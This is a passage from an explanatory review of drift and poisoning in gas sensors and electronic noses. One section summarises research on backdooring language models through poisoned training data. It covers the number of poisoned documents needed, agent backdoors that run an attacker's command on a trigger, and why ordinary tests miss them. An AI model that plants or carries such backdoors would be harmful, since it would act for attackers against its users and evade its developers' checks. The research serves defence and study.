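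The random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 decision trees, did best in this respect. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that its trees disagree more on drifted readings, which lowers the average confidence. But its confidence also became less reliable. All the classifiers had looked well calibrated in the first ten months, so the results from that period did not show which one's calibration would degrade least.

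### Sixty-two sensors over one year

The San Diego dataset contains only the computed features, but Wörner and colleagues published the full resistance curves of their 62 tin-dioxide nanowire sensors, measured on 39 days over 12 months. Each day they ran 18 samples: ethanol in water, and two concentrations each of diacetyl (which smells of butter) and 2-phenylethanol (which smells of roses). This gave 700 usable recordings.

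They calculated each sensor's baseline variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a sensor that averages 100 kilohms with a standard deviation of 30 kilohms has a variation of 30 per cent. Within a day, the variation was between 0.38 and 1.21 per cent, depending on the sensor. Over the year it was between 25.74 and 40.77 per cent, more than 20 times as large. These figures do not translate directly into lost accuracy, because features such as the relative difference can cancel much of a baseline's drift.

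Across the array, there was almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much a sensor varied within a day and how much it varied over the year. A manufacturer who tests sensors for repeatability over an afternoon would therefore learn almost nothing about which ones will drift least. However, all 62 sensors use the same oxide and their daily variation covers a narrow range, so the correlation might be stronger in an array of mixed types.

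Wörner and colleagues measured every substance every day, so the date doesn't reveal the substance. They kept the same order each day to make the days comparable, but residue from the previous sample, or any other regular change during the day, could then help a classifier guess the next substance. They measured ethanol twice a day, at the start and in the middle, so users of the data can check for this problem by testing whether a classifier can tell the two groups of ethanol samples apart.

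### What a sealed chamber leaves out

Each record comes from a single array, so neither shows how far two instruments of the same design would diverge over the same period. Researchers also cannot use either record to separate ageing from poisoning. Warner and colleagues mention that the San Diego researchers exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches. Wörner and colleagues ran extra measurements to imitate ordinary use, but these are not in their dataset. These extra exposures make the drift more realistic, but users of the data do not know everything the sensors were exposed to.

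The air was also simpler than in most workplaces. In San Diego, researchers exposed the sensors to one pure gas at a time in air at 10 per cent relative humidity. Wörner and colleagues used humid air but no complex mixtures. A sensor beside a compost heap is exposed to dozens of compounds at once, and its operator can't wait for the background to clear.

The laboratory also chooses which gas comes next, so researchers can calculate accuracy for every batch, but the proportions of the gases are artificial. The ensemble's 55 per cent accuracy on batch 10 therefore does not indicate how often instruments fail in working plants, which only trials in such plants can show.

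### A gas identified before its release

The San Diego group published a second dataset in 2013, recorded in a wind tunnel to study how sensors respond to gas in moving air. Later papers sometimes confuse it with the 2012 dataset, which has the same first author and uses sensors from the same manufacturer.

| | 2012 dataset | 2013 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Sealed chamber | Wind tunnel |
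| Sensors | 16 | 72, on nine boards |
| Gases | 6 | 10 |
| Measurements | 13,910 | 18,000 |
| Period | 36 months | 16 months |
| Order of gases | Random | In blocks, mostly one gas at a time |
| Published data | Computed features, in ten batches | Full curves, with date and time |

In the wind tunnel, each recording lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and colleagues (2015), in *Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel*, wrote that the researchers chose the gas at random for each measurement. But each data file's name begins with the date and time of the recording, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings*. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, used these names to reconstruct the order.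 They found that the researchers had recorded the gases in blocks, often several weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one measurement to the next. Jordi Fonollosa co-wrote both the 2015 and 2022 papers.

Because the sensors drifted between blocks, each gas had its own typical baseline. Dennler and colleagues trained a support-vector classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas was released. The classifier in effect learned to recognise the block, and it identified the correct gas in 94.3 per cent of randomly held-out recordings, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among the ten gases.

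Dennler and colleagues tried the usual remedy of baseline subtraction, taking each sensor's starting value away from the rest of that sensor's recording. Accuracy at the very start fell to chance, because every reading there was now zero. Five seconds later, still without any gas, it was clearly above chance. It reached about 80 per cent at 35 seconds, around when the gas was arriving at the sensors, and nearly 100 per cent at 40 seconds.

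Subtraction failed because the sensors were still changing during each recording. As an invented example, suppose a sensor starts the toluene block at 30 kilohms and falls by 0.02 kilohms per second, perhaps because it is still recovering from the previous exposure. It starts the methane block at 40 kilohms and rises by 0.01 kilohms per second. After subtraction, both recordings start at zero, but ten seconds later they are at −0.2 and +0.1 kilohms, and a classifier can separate them again. Subtraction removes the starting level but leaves the slope, and in the real data the slopes also differed between blocks.

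To measure how much real information about the gases remained, Dennler and colleagues chose three that the San Diego group had recorded close together in time: methanol, ethylene and butanol. They dropped the sensor that drifted most and used a board that drifted less. Without subtraction, accuracy was about 75 per cent before the gas arrived and hardly changed afterwards. With subtraction, it stayed near the chance level of 33 per cent until the release, then rose to just over 60 per cent. That figure may understate what the sensors can do, because the board stood to one side of the plume and probably received less gas.

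Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test gas classifiers without precautions against this problem. None described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported an accuracy of 100 per cent. How much each publication overestimated accuracy is unknown, because they used different parts of the data and few published their code. Studies that use the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source avoid the problem, because they rely on fluctuations in the plume and do not identify the gas.

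*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses the wind-tunnel data and treats the sensors' six distances from the source as increasing levels of drift, with four metres as the most extreme. But a sensor four metres away gives a weaker reading because less gas reaches it. If drift is defined as a changed response to the same sample, this is not drift, because the sample has changed.

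### The dispute over a neuromorphic odour learner

One of the 18 publications, *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Imam and Cleland, 2019; journal version 2020), became the subject of a public dispute. It presented an algorithm modelled on the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing in a mammal's brain. The algorithm runs on Loihi, an Intel chip that imitates networks of neurons. The network learned one snapshot of the 72 wind-tunnel sensors for each of ten gases. Imam and Cleland then corrupted the snapshots with noise, in one test replacing 60 per cent of the readings, and the network restored the originals.

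In 2024, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker reran the public code and published three objections in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. First, the network "recognised" toluene just as well from snapshots taken at 15 seconds, five seconds before the release. Second, when they trained it on one release of a gas and tested it on another, it failed. With the baseline subtracted, it failed even without added noise. Third, a simple program did at least as well on the original test just by counting how many readings in the corrupted snapshot exactly matched those in each stored one.

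Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024), in *Reply to: Limitations in odour recognition*, accepted the criticism of the dataset but considered it irrelevant to their result. They wrote that they had deliberately excluded drift by taking single snapshots and adding their own noise to imitate background odours. They attributed the failure on separate releases to turbulence, which exposes each of the 72 scattered sensors to a different concentration each time. They also considered restoring a corrupted pattern a form of generalisation.

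Their answer to the third objection is convincing. When they added 1 to every reading, the counting program identified none of ten samples correctly. It also accepted all 100 random patterns as known gases, whereas their network accepted only one. The other two objections are harder to dismiss. Both sides agree that the network does not recognise a second release of the same gas. It also restores snapshots taken without any gas equally well, so the original test measures memory for patterns of numbers. Recognising an odour means giving the same answer on different occasions, which that test did not require.

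### Random splits and splits by time

Developers often test a classifier with a random split, in which they shuffle all the measurements, train on most of them and test on the rest. If the laboratory presented the gases in random order, this split hides drift. The training data include samples from every month, so the classifier has already learned how the sensors behaved around the time of each test sample. A classifier in use lacks this advantage because it cannot be trained on future samples. If the laboratory presented the gases in blocks, the classifier can use drift to help identify the gas, which inflates its score. A split by time, which trains on earlier measurements and tests on later ones, avoids the first problem.

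The 2012 dataset shows how much the choice matters. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) lists scores between 98.9 and 100 per cent for support-vector classifiers tested by repeated splits within a single batch. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, tested one small neural network in three ways:

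| Training data | Test data | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of batch 1, chosen at random | The rest of batch 1 | 92.6% |
| Batch 1 | Later batches | 38.7% |
| All batches before the test batch | The next batch | 89.0% |

The first result implies about one error in 13 answers, but the same network was wrong more than half the time on later batches. The third result assumes that the operator keeps collecting labelled samples and retraining, so it is of little use for predicting the accuracy of an instrument that nobody recalibrates. Schaller and colleagues also conclude that random splits overestimate accuracy on this dataset, and they propose training on the early batches and testing on the late ones. According to *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, the samples within a batch are not in chronological order, so the data cannot be split more finely by time.

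Splitting the wind-tunnel data by time cannot solve the problem with it. If a researcher trains on the first months and tests on the last, the test includes gases that were absent from the training data. If the researcher instead divides each gas's block into an earlier and a later part, both parts share that block's baseline, so the false clue remains. Researchers have to prevent the problem when they design the experiment. Dennler and colleagues (2022) recommend presenting the gases in a randomised order and measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Where a random order is impractical, they advise repeating the whole set of gases at well-separated times, then training and testing on different repetitions.

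Near-identical samples cause a related problem even over short periods. *Leakage-Free Benchmarking of Electronic Noses for Beef Freshness* uses readings from 12 cuts of beef, and these readings barely change from one minute to the next. A random split would put neighbouring minutes in both the training and test data, so the score would partly measure memorisation. The benchmark therefore tests on one whole cut at a time and trains on the other eleven.

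*Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten classifiers on breath data from 1,234 people measured over 13 weeks. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random person without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing on weeks separate from those used for training lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.12 compared with splitting the data at random. The best classifiers still reached 0.74 to 0.76 for some lung conditions, but results for some other diseases were close to chance.

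Even these splits do not fully imitate use in a clinic. For diabetes, the test weeks are the first three, so the classifier trains on later patients and is tested on earlier ones. For tuberculosis, all the tuberculosis patients came from the last two weeks, when the researchers were at a second hospital, measuring only tuberculosis patients and healthy volunteers. A classifier that could recognise the hospital, or the state of the sensors in those weeks, would have a good clue to the diagnosis. That clue is present in both training and testing, because the classifier trains on the tuberculosis patients of week 12 and is tested on those of week 13.

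## Exposure experiments: poisoned sensors and poisoned training data

Exposure experiments can separate the effects of poisoning from those of ageing, which the long laboratory records could not. A laboratory measures how a sensor responds to known gases, exposes it to a poison for minutes or hours, and measures again before the sensor has had much time to age. In a comparable experiment, AI researchers add corrupted documents to a language model's training text and test how the model behaves.

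### Silica on a hot surface

The silicone vapours that poison sensors are largely siloxanes, compounds of silicon and oxygen that cosmetics, cleaning products and plastics give off. *Towards Low Temperature Operation of Catalytic Gas Sensors* reports that one of them, hexamethyldisiloxane, is stable up to 300 °C but increasingly turns into silicon dioxide (silica) above that. The heat a sensor needs to detect gas can therefore also turn the vapour into a solid deposit. Electron-microscope images in *Self-Test Procedures for Gas Sensors Embedded in Microreactor Systems* (Helwig, Hackner and colleagues, 2018) show small silica particles on tin-dioxide nanowires after such exposure.

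According to *Rational Design and Fabrication of MEMS Gas Sensors With Long‐Term Stability*, sulphur compounds and nitrogen oxides can form a stable layer on a sensor's oxide. The sensor then responds more weakly and slowly, recovers poorly and may give false alarms.

Researchers express a dose of poison as concentration multiplied by time. Under the European standard, domestic gas detectors must keep working after 40 minutes in about 10 parts per million (ppm) of hexamethyldisiloxane, a dose of roughly 7 ppm-hours. *Siloxane treatment of metal oxide semiconductor gas sensors in temperature-cycled operation* (Schultealbert, Uzun and colleagues, 2020) calculates that indoor air at the siloxane limit proposed by Germany's environment agency would deliver this dose in 5 to 11 days.

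Schultealbert and colleagues, at Saarland University, gave a commercial tin-dioxide sensor much larger doses in 12 steps. After each step, they measured its response to 2 ppm each of acetone, carbon monoxide and hydrogen in turn. They repeatedly dropped the sensor's temperature from 450 °C to a lower level. Just after a drop, the surface still holds more captured electrons than it would at equilibrium, and how quickly the film's conductance changes shows how fast the gas reacts with the surface.

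The first dose, three hours at 11 ppm, cut this reaction rate by about 40 per cent for hydrogen and 60 per cent for the other two gases. Tripling the total dose raised the losses to 70 and 95 per cent. The damage accumulated even though the researchers flushed the system with clean air for at least an hour after each dose. They estimate that the first dose corresponds to between six months and a year of exposure in a home with a high siloxane level, the 90th percentile in a German survey of homes.

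Yet the first dose hardly changed the sensor's settled reading, taken once the conductance had levelled off. Silica slows both the capture of electrons by oxygen and their release by the gas. The settled reading depends on the balance between the two, so it can stay the same or even rise as both slow down. A test with a known gas at a steady temperature would not have revealed the poisoning at this stage.

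Siloxane levels can be much higher inside a device. Rüffer, Hoehne and Bühler (2018), in *New Digital Metal-Oxide (MOx) Sensor Platform*, put a commercial sensor in a mobile phone, whose parts give off siloxanes, and regularly exposed it to 0.5 ppm of ethanol. The signal rose at first, then dropped within days and was close to zero after two weeks. In a faster test with a different siloxane, two commercial sensors lost more than 90 per cent of their response to ethanol, while a sensor made by Sensirion, the researchers' employer, changed little.

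| Exposure | Dose in ppm-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European standard | 7 | Detector must still work |
| Schultealbert and colleagues, first dose | 33 | Reaction rate down 40% for hydrogen, 60% for acetone and carbon monoxide |
| The same sensor, running total after the second dose | 99 | Down 70% and 95% |
| Rüffer and colleagues, up to 200 hours | Up to 50,000 | Two commercial sensors' response to ethanol down more than 90% |

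Converting such doses into years of use is uncertain. Rüffer and colleagues intended their test to represent ten years at 40 parts per billion, but that exposure comes to only about 3,500 ppm-hours. Either the full test is harsher than ten years of use, or a concentrated dose does less damage than the same dose spread over years.

### Unequal losses change the pattern

Suppose hydrogen and acetone each give a signal of 10 on the Saarland sensor before poisoning. With the losses in reaction rate above, they would give 6 and 4 after the first dose, and 3 and 0.5 after the second. The ratio of the hydrogen signal to the acetone signal would rise from 1 to 1.5 and then to 6, so the sensor would become less sensitive to both gases but more selective for hydrogen. Some manufacturers of hydrogen sensors deposit silica deliberately to get this selectivity.

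This effect harms instruments that have to identify several gases. Schultealbert and colleagues plotted the reaction rate at five temperatures, which gives each gas a characteristic curve. Before poisoning, the curves for hydrogen and acetone differed at the two highest temperatures. After the first dose, they were nearly parallel, so a classifier that relies on their shape would be less able to tell the gases apart.

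Helwig and colleagues also found that poisoning weakened the response to carbon monoxide, ethanol and nitrogen dioxide, while the response to hydrogen hardly changed. They link the difference to the mass of the molecules. Schultealbert and colleagues suggest that the reactions need different amounts of energy or happen at different sites on the surface. They also reject the view that poisoning doesn't impair the hydrogen response, because the reaction rate in their experiment eventually fell to 13 per cent, even though the settled reading rose above its original level.

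A classifier can still work after some sensor poisoning if it uses the right features. Schüler, Sauerwald and Schütze (2015), in *A novel approach for detecting HMDSO poisoning of metal oxide gas sensors*, trained a classifier to distinguish clean air, ethanol and carbon monoxide, then poisoned the sensor. The readings shifted so far that the classifier could no longer identify the gases reliably. The researchers then rescaled each temperature cycle so that its lowest conductance was 0 and its highest was 1. This reduced the shift, and clean air remained distinct from the two gases, but the classifier still could not identify the gases correctly.

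A second experiment used new sensors, a different temperature cycle and features from short periods soon after each temperature change. One sensor's data gave 100 per cent correct answers up to the highest dose, and the other sensor's results looked similar. But that dose was only 15 ppm-hours, less than half of Schultealbert and colleagues' first step. By their conversion, it represents roughly three to five months in a home with a high siloxane level.

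The features that worked best for identifying gases were poor at measuring the poisoning. A classifier using them to estimate which of six doses the sensor had received was right less than half the time. In the first experiment, raw conductance in clean air identified which of five doses the sensor had received in 97.5 per cent of cases. An instrument could therefore use one set of features to identify the gas and another to decide when to replace the sensor.

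A single steady reading in clean air cannot reveal lost sensitivity, but this result suggests that a temperature cycle can, because it also measures how fast the sensor's surface reacts with oxygen. Since the share of oxygen in ordinary air is nearly constant, Schultealbert and colleagues propose using it as a built-in reference gas. In their data, the rates for oxygen and hydrogen fell in proportion after the first dose. The unpoisoned sensor did not fit this relationship, so an operator would have to expose a new sensor to some siloxane before using the correction. The researchers also call for tests under more realistic conditions.

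Helwig and colleagues suggest water vapour as the reference, because its effect on the sensor weakens with poisoning and an unheated humidity sensor can measure its true level. An unheated sensor is too cool to turn siloxanes into silica.

### Why a poisoned bead still reads zero

Catalytic-bead detectors warn of flammable gas before it reaches an explosive concentration. Firth, Jones and Jones, in *Flammable Gas Detectors* (1973), describe a platinum coil inside a heated bead about a millimetre across. The gas burns on a catalyst carried by the bead, usually palladium or platinum, and the heat raises the coil's resistance. Many detectors contain a second bead without a catalyst, and a circuit measures the difference between the two. *Co3O4-Based Materials as Potential Catalysts for Methane Detection in Catalytic Gas Sensors* explains that the second bead responds only to surrounding conditions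 such as temperature and humidity, so the circuit can cancel their effects.

In clean air, nothing burns on either bead, so the detector reads zero whether or not silica has covered the catalyst. The silica reduces the detector's sensitivity without changing this baseline. If a detector has lost three-quarters of its sensitivity and its alarm is set at 20 per cent of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that can explode, the alarm will sound only when the true level reaches 80 per cent of that limit.

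ICS Schneider, a supplier of gas detectors, warns that a poisoned detector starts up normally and may report no internal fault. HSE's *Leak / gas detection*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, lists an "undetected unsafe state (reading zero)" among the hazards that a site's safety report should address.

Some damage remains hidden even when the operator tests the bead with a known gas. Firth and colleagues give the signal as

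V = K · D · ΔH · C

where K is a constant, D measures how fast the gas diffuses through air, ΔH is the heat it releases when it burns, and C is its concentration. The formula has no term for the condition of the catalyst, because a healthy bead has more catalyst than it needs and burns all the gas that reaches it. A poison first uses up this spare capacity while the readings stay correct. Only then does the signal fall, which is why Firth and colleagues recommend frequent checks with known concentrations wherever silicones are present.

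Whether a bead recovers depends on the substance. A few parts per million of a gas containing halogens, such as chlorine, can cut the signal by more than half, but the bead recovers in clean air. Compounds of silicon, phosphorus or metals leave a solid residue and damage the bead permanently. *Characterization of Pt/γ-Al2O3 catalysts deactivated by hexamethyldisiloxane* (2004) found that the silicon tended to settle on the platinum rather than on the alumina supporting it, and so blocked the active part of the catalyst. Envirotech Online's *The Effect of Poisons and Inhibitors on Catalytic Combustible Gas Sensors (Pellistors)* lists sulphur compounds both as poisons and as inhibitors, which slow the sensor or reduce its response.

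A charcoal filter protects the bead from halogens, but it also removes hydrocarbons heavier than propane, so the detector can no longer measure those.

Envirotech Online notes that a detector with an inhibited bead may fail to measure methane but still measure pentane. Methane is harder to burn, so a weakened catalyst fails on it first. A detector that misses methane could still pass a test with pentane, so the article recommends testing with methane even if the operator calibrates with another gas.

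### Hidden behaviours in language models

Data poisoning corrupts a model through the examples it learns from. One form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can try this with language models because developers train them on vast amounts of text from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much corrupted text a backdoor requires in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models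 had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers judged each attack by how much it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 a successful attack and found rises above 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

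In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model into a usable assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

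| Parameters | Test prompts on which the command appeared, first type of trigger | Second type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The amount of poison was also much larger than in the 2025 study, about 100 million tokens (word fragments) compared with 420,000. But the largest model still produced the command on some prompts when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens.

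The backdoor became stronger in larger models in the 2026 study but not in the 2025 study, possibly because the amount of clean text grew with model size in the 2025 study and stayed the same in the later one.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3. When the test prompts lacked the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same contrast when the poison entered during post-training. Corrupting about 90 examples, or 2 per cent of those that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, made the attack succeed on more than 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it.

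### Where the shared word misleads

A poisoned bead in clean air and a backdoored model on ordinary prompts both behave normally. But poisoning a sensor changes its readings, whereas a backdoored model receives normal inputs and training has put part of its decision boundary in the wrong place. Monitoring the inputs for changes can't reveal the problem until someone uses the trigger, and perhaps not even then if the trigger looks ordinary.

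Sensor poisoning is usually an accident, and chemistry limits where the damage can occur. An operator worried about methane can test the sensor with methane. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model can choose a trigger that the developer is unlikely to test. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a random test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Testing phrases similar to the trigger may not help either, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments such phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor.

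Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm. A backdoor that affects one input in a million barely changes the average, but an attacker may need only one harmful command. Souly and colleagues therefore recommend research on defences that do not rely on routine tests, such as filtering the training data and searching the finished model for backdoors. They also suggest that continued training on clean data may eventually remove some backdoors.

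### Models that learn from live inputs

The closest AI counterpart to a poisoned sensor is a model that keeps updating itself on the inputs it receives, often to adapt to distribution shift. The inputs it classifies can damage it, just as the air a sensor measures can damage the sensor. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies an image classifier shared by an attacker and ordinary users. The attacker submits altered inputs, the model updates itself on them, and the researchers count the resulting errors on the other users' inputs.

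*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that even a low proportion of poisoned inputs could significantly reduce performance, although the attacker could not choose when they arrived. Later clean inputs did not always repair the damage, and in one test they brought the model back to only 64.47 per cent.

Since this damage affects ordinary inputs, developers can look for it with ordinary labelled examples. Testing the current version of the model on a stored set of images can reveal harmful updates, though not a faulty camera.

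## Correction experiments: repairing drift without new labelled samples

Since the early 1990s, chemists have looked for ways to correct drift by calculation to avoid frequent recalibration. Some methods adjust the readings and others adjust the classifier. All start from a classifier trained on labelled samples, but they differ in what else they need and what they assume about the drift.

| Method | Additional data | Main assumption |
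|---|---|---|
| Component correction | Repeated readings of a reference gas | Every gas drifts in the same direction as the reference |
| Orthogonal signal correction | Old labelled samples that already contain drift | Later drift resembles the drift in those samples |
| Classifier ensemble | New labelled samples, batch after batch | The next batch resembles the latest labelled one |
| Domain adaptation | New unlabelled samples, and in some versions a few labelled ones | Matching the old and new readings also matches the gases |
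| Self-labelling | New unlabelled samples | The classifier's own answers are still mostly right |

### Subtracting the direction of drift

Component correction, which Artursson and colleagues proposed in 2000, begins with repeated readings of one reference gas. Suppose the two-sensor nose gives (3, 3) for a reference mixture, then (2.8, 3.2) a week later and (2.6, 3.4) the week after. The readings are moving in the direction (−1, 1). In a real array, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the reference readings vary most. Chemists write this direction as a column of numbers p, scaled to length 1. For a new sample X, written as a row, the correction is

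t = X·p

X_corrected = X − t·pᵀ

where pᵀ is p written as a row. The number t measures how far the sample lies along the drift direction, and the second line subtracts that part of the reading.

In the example, p is (−1, 1)/√2. The reading for ethanol is (4, 2), so t is (−4 + 2)/√2 = −√2, and t·pᵀ is (1, −1). Subtracting t·pᵀ from the reading gives (3, 3). The reading for acetone is (2, 4), so t is √2 and t·pᵀ is (−1, 1), and the corrected reading is also (3, 3). The correction has removed the only difference between the two gases along with the drift.

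If the drift runs along (1, 1) instead, ethanol becomes (1, −1) and acetone (−1, 1). The old rule still works, because sensor A still reads higher for ethanol. But a third gas that affects both sensors equally would end up at (0, 0), the same as clean air.

The poisoned nose from the earlier example lies between these cases. Only sensor A changes, so the drift direction is A's axis, and the correction sets A to zero for every sample. That leaves only sensor B, where a reading of 2 could mean one unit of ethanol or half a unit of acetone. A real array has dozens of dimensions and can usually do without one or two.

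Rudnitskaya describes a test of the method by Artursson and colleagues, who exposed metal-oxide sensors to hydrogen, ammonia, ethanol, ethene and mixtures of these over two months, using a mixture of all four as the reference. Component correction gave better classification than either no correction or simply rescaling each sensor. But it relies on all the gases drifting in the same direction as the reference. Rudnitskaya warns that when they do not, the correction works poorly and also removes information about the sample. The exposure experiments give a reason to expect such differences, since siloxane weakened a sensor's response to acetone more than its response to hydrogen.

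One way to correct drift is to look for a direction of variation that all the gases share. Ziyatdinov and colleagues tried this with 17 polymer sensors and three vapours over seven months. They estimated the shared direction from the first 1,000 or 1,200 of 3,484 measurements, and using it gave better results than ordinary component correction. However, the operator must measure every gas during that first period, instead of just one reference.

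A correction also goes out of date. In another test that Rudnitskaya reviews, Gutierrez-Osuna used ten metal-oxide sensors to identify four spices over three months. The correction used readings of the cleaning air and a reference gas. After at least five days of calibration, it kept accuracy at 95 per cent for up to ten further sessions, compared with 70 to 80 per cent without it. The benefit shrank as time passed after calibration. Drift models typically need several weeks of measurements, and Rudnitskaya expects an operator would eventually have to collect several more weeks of measurements.

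### Using old labels to protect the difference between gases

Orthogonal signal correction uses the labels of the calibration samples instead of the reference gas. It removes variation in the readings that is uncorrelated with those labels. If the drift in the two-sensor example runs along (1, 1), the method can remove it, because moving in that direction doesn't make a sample look more like either gas. If the drift runs along (−1, 1), the method doesn't remove it, because that direction separates ethanol from acetone. This preserves the difference the classifier uses to tell the gases apart, but the readings keep drifting towards the boundary.

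Padilla and colleagues tested the method on 17 polymer sensors exposed to ammonia, propanoic acid and butanol over ten months. They fitted both the correction and the classifier using only data from the first 15 days. According to Rudnitskaya, accuracy on later data ranged from 80 to 98 per cent with the correction and from 64 to 93 per cent without it. With component correction, it ranged from 78 to 97 per cent, so the labels added little accuracy in this test.

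Di Carlo, Falasconi and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing pattern recognition accuracy for chemical sensing by evolutionary based drift compensation*, raise two practical objections to methods of this kind. The calibration data must already contain a lot of drift, but factories tend to calibrate quickly. And if an operator later adds a new gas, the correction may discard the variation that would identify it.

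### Ensembles need fresh labels

A classifier ensemble, like the one Vergara and colleagues tested on the San Diego data, combines the votes of classifiers trained on successive labelled batches instead of correcting the readings. It weights each vote by the classifier's accuracy on the latest batch. If three classifiers score 90, 60 and 50 per cent on that batch, their weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the first classifier's output is ethanol and the other two give acetone, the ensemble's output is acetone, by 0.55 to 0.45.

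*Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* adds a second layer of weights. A classifier for five gases can consist of ten smaller ones, each separating one pair of gases. Drift reduces accuracy more on some pairs than on others, so the paper also weights each pair by its recent accuracy. The researchers trained on the first one to five batches of the three-year San Diego record and tested on the later ones. Their ensemble beat ordinary ensembles and single classifiers on most of the test batches.

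The weights changed a lot whenever a new batch arrived, because the newest classifier usually scored best on its own data. Calculating the weights from all the labelled batches together made them steadier and slightly improved accuracy. But according to the paper, every such ensemble will get worse over time if the sensors keep drifting. Without new labels, the operator cannot train new classifiers or find out which old ones still work.

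Active learning reduces the number of labels needed but still requires some. The program selects the few new samples that would be most useful for updating the classifier, and the operator identifies them. This suits an instrument whose samples a chemist can analyse afterwards, but a gas that has already blown away can't be labelled.

### Matching old and new readings

The simplest forms of domain adaptation combine the sensors' readings to make the calibration data and the drifted data look alike, then train the classifier on the combined readings. One such method, domain regularised component analysis, keeps the combinations that vary widely across samples but have similar averages in the old and new data.

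This can go wrong even if no sensor has drifted. Suppose the calibration data contained equal amounts of ethanol and acetone, with an average reading of (3, 3). The next month, nine samples in ten are ethanol, and the average moves to (3.8, 2.2). The two averages differ along (1, −1), which is also the direction that separates the gases. A method that keeps only the direction in which the averages agree will give ethanol and acetone the same value.

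According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026), samples of different gases often overlap after this kind of matching. Later versions use the labels on the old samples to keep each gas's samples close together and separate from those of other gases, or try to preserve the local shape of the data. The new samples have no labels, so these versions still have to assume which old samples they correspond to.

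Many recent methods use adversarial training. One part of a neural network is trained to tell old samples from new ones, while another is trained to produce features that make them indistinguishable. A third part learns to identify the gas from those features. The network may mistake a gas that was absent from training for a known one, so some researchers have added an "unknown" category. According to the review, adversarial networks are also sensitive to their settings and need more computing power than small sensor devices usually have.

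Some domain-adaptation methods do use new labels. The extreme learning machines that Zhang and Zhang proposed in 2015 kept accuracy close to or above 90 per cent on the San Diego data, but one version needed 20 to 30 labelled samples from the new conditions and the other needed 40 to 50. Rudnitskaya considers these numbers relatively large.

### When the classifier supplies its own labels

Self-labelling needs only the samples an instrument measures in ordinary use. The classifier labels each sample, and the program updates the model as if that label were correct. If drift is slow, each update can adjust the model to the shifted readings before they cross a category boundary. Martinelli and colleagues used this approach with four metal-oxide sensors and five gases over 18 months, and Rudnitskaya reports an improvement from 81 to 95 per cent.

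Di Carlo and colleagues used self-labelling to correct the readings instead of the classifier. Their program multiplies each sample by a table of correction coefficients, so each sensor's reading can affect the correction of every other. The classifier assigns each corrected sample to a class. A search procedure then adjusts the coefficients to bring each sample closer to the centre of its assigned class, as measured in the calibration data.

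This can fail on the poisoned nose. Ethanol now reads (0.8, 2) and acetone reads (0.4, 4), and the classifier labels both as acetone. A table of four coefficients can move both readings exactly onto acetone's old centre at (2, 4). The total distance is then zero, the best possible result by the program's measure, but the instrument can no longer recognise ethanol.

The real data came from six metal-oxide sensors that measured five vapours over one month. The researchers trained on the first 20 samples of each vapour and tested on the other 445. They tried four classifiers and four ways of measuring the distance to a class centre. The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of each class into account, and the other three are variations that penalise distant samples differently. The last four columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

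| Classifier | Accuracy without correction | Mahalanobis | Exponential | Linear step | Exponential step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 45% | +13 | −21 | +21 | +16 |
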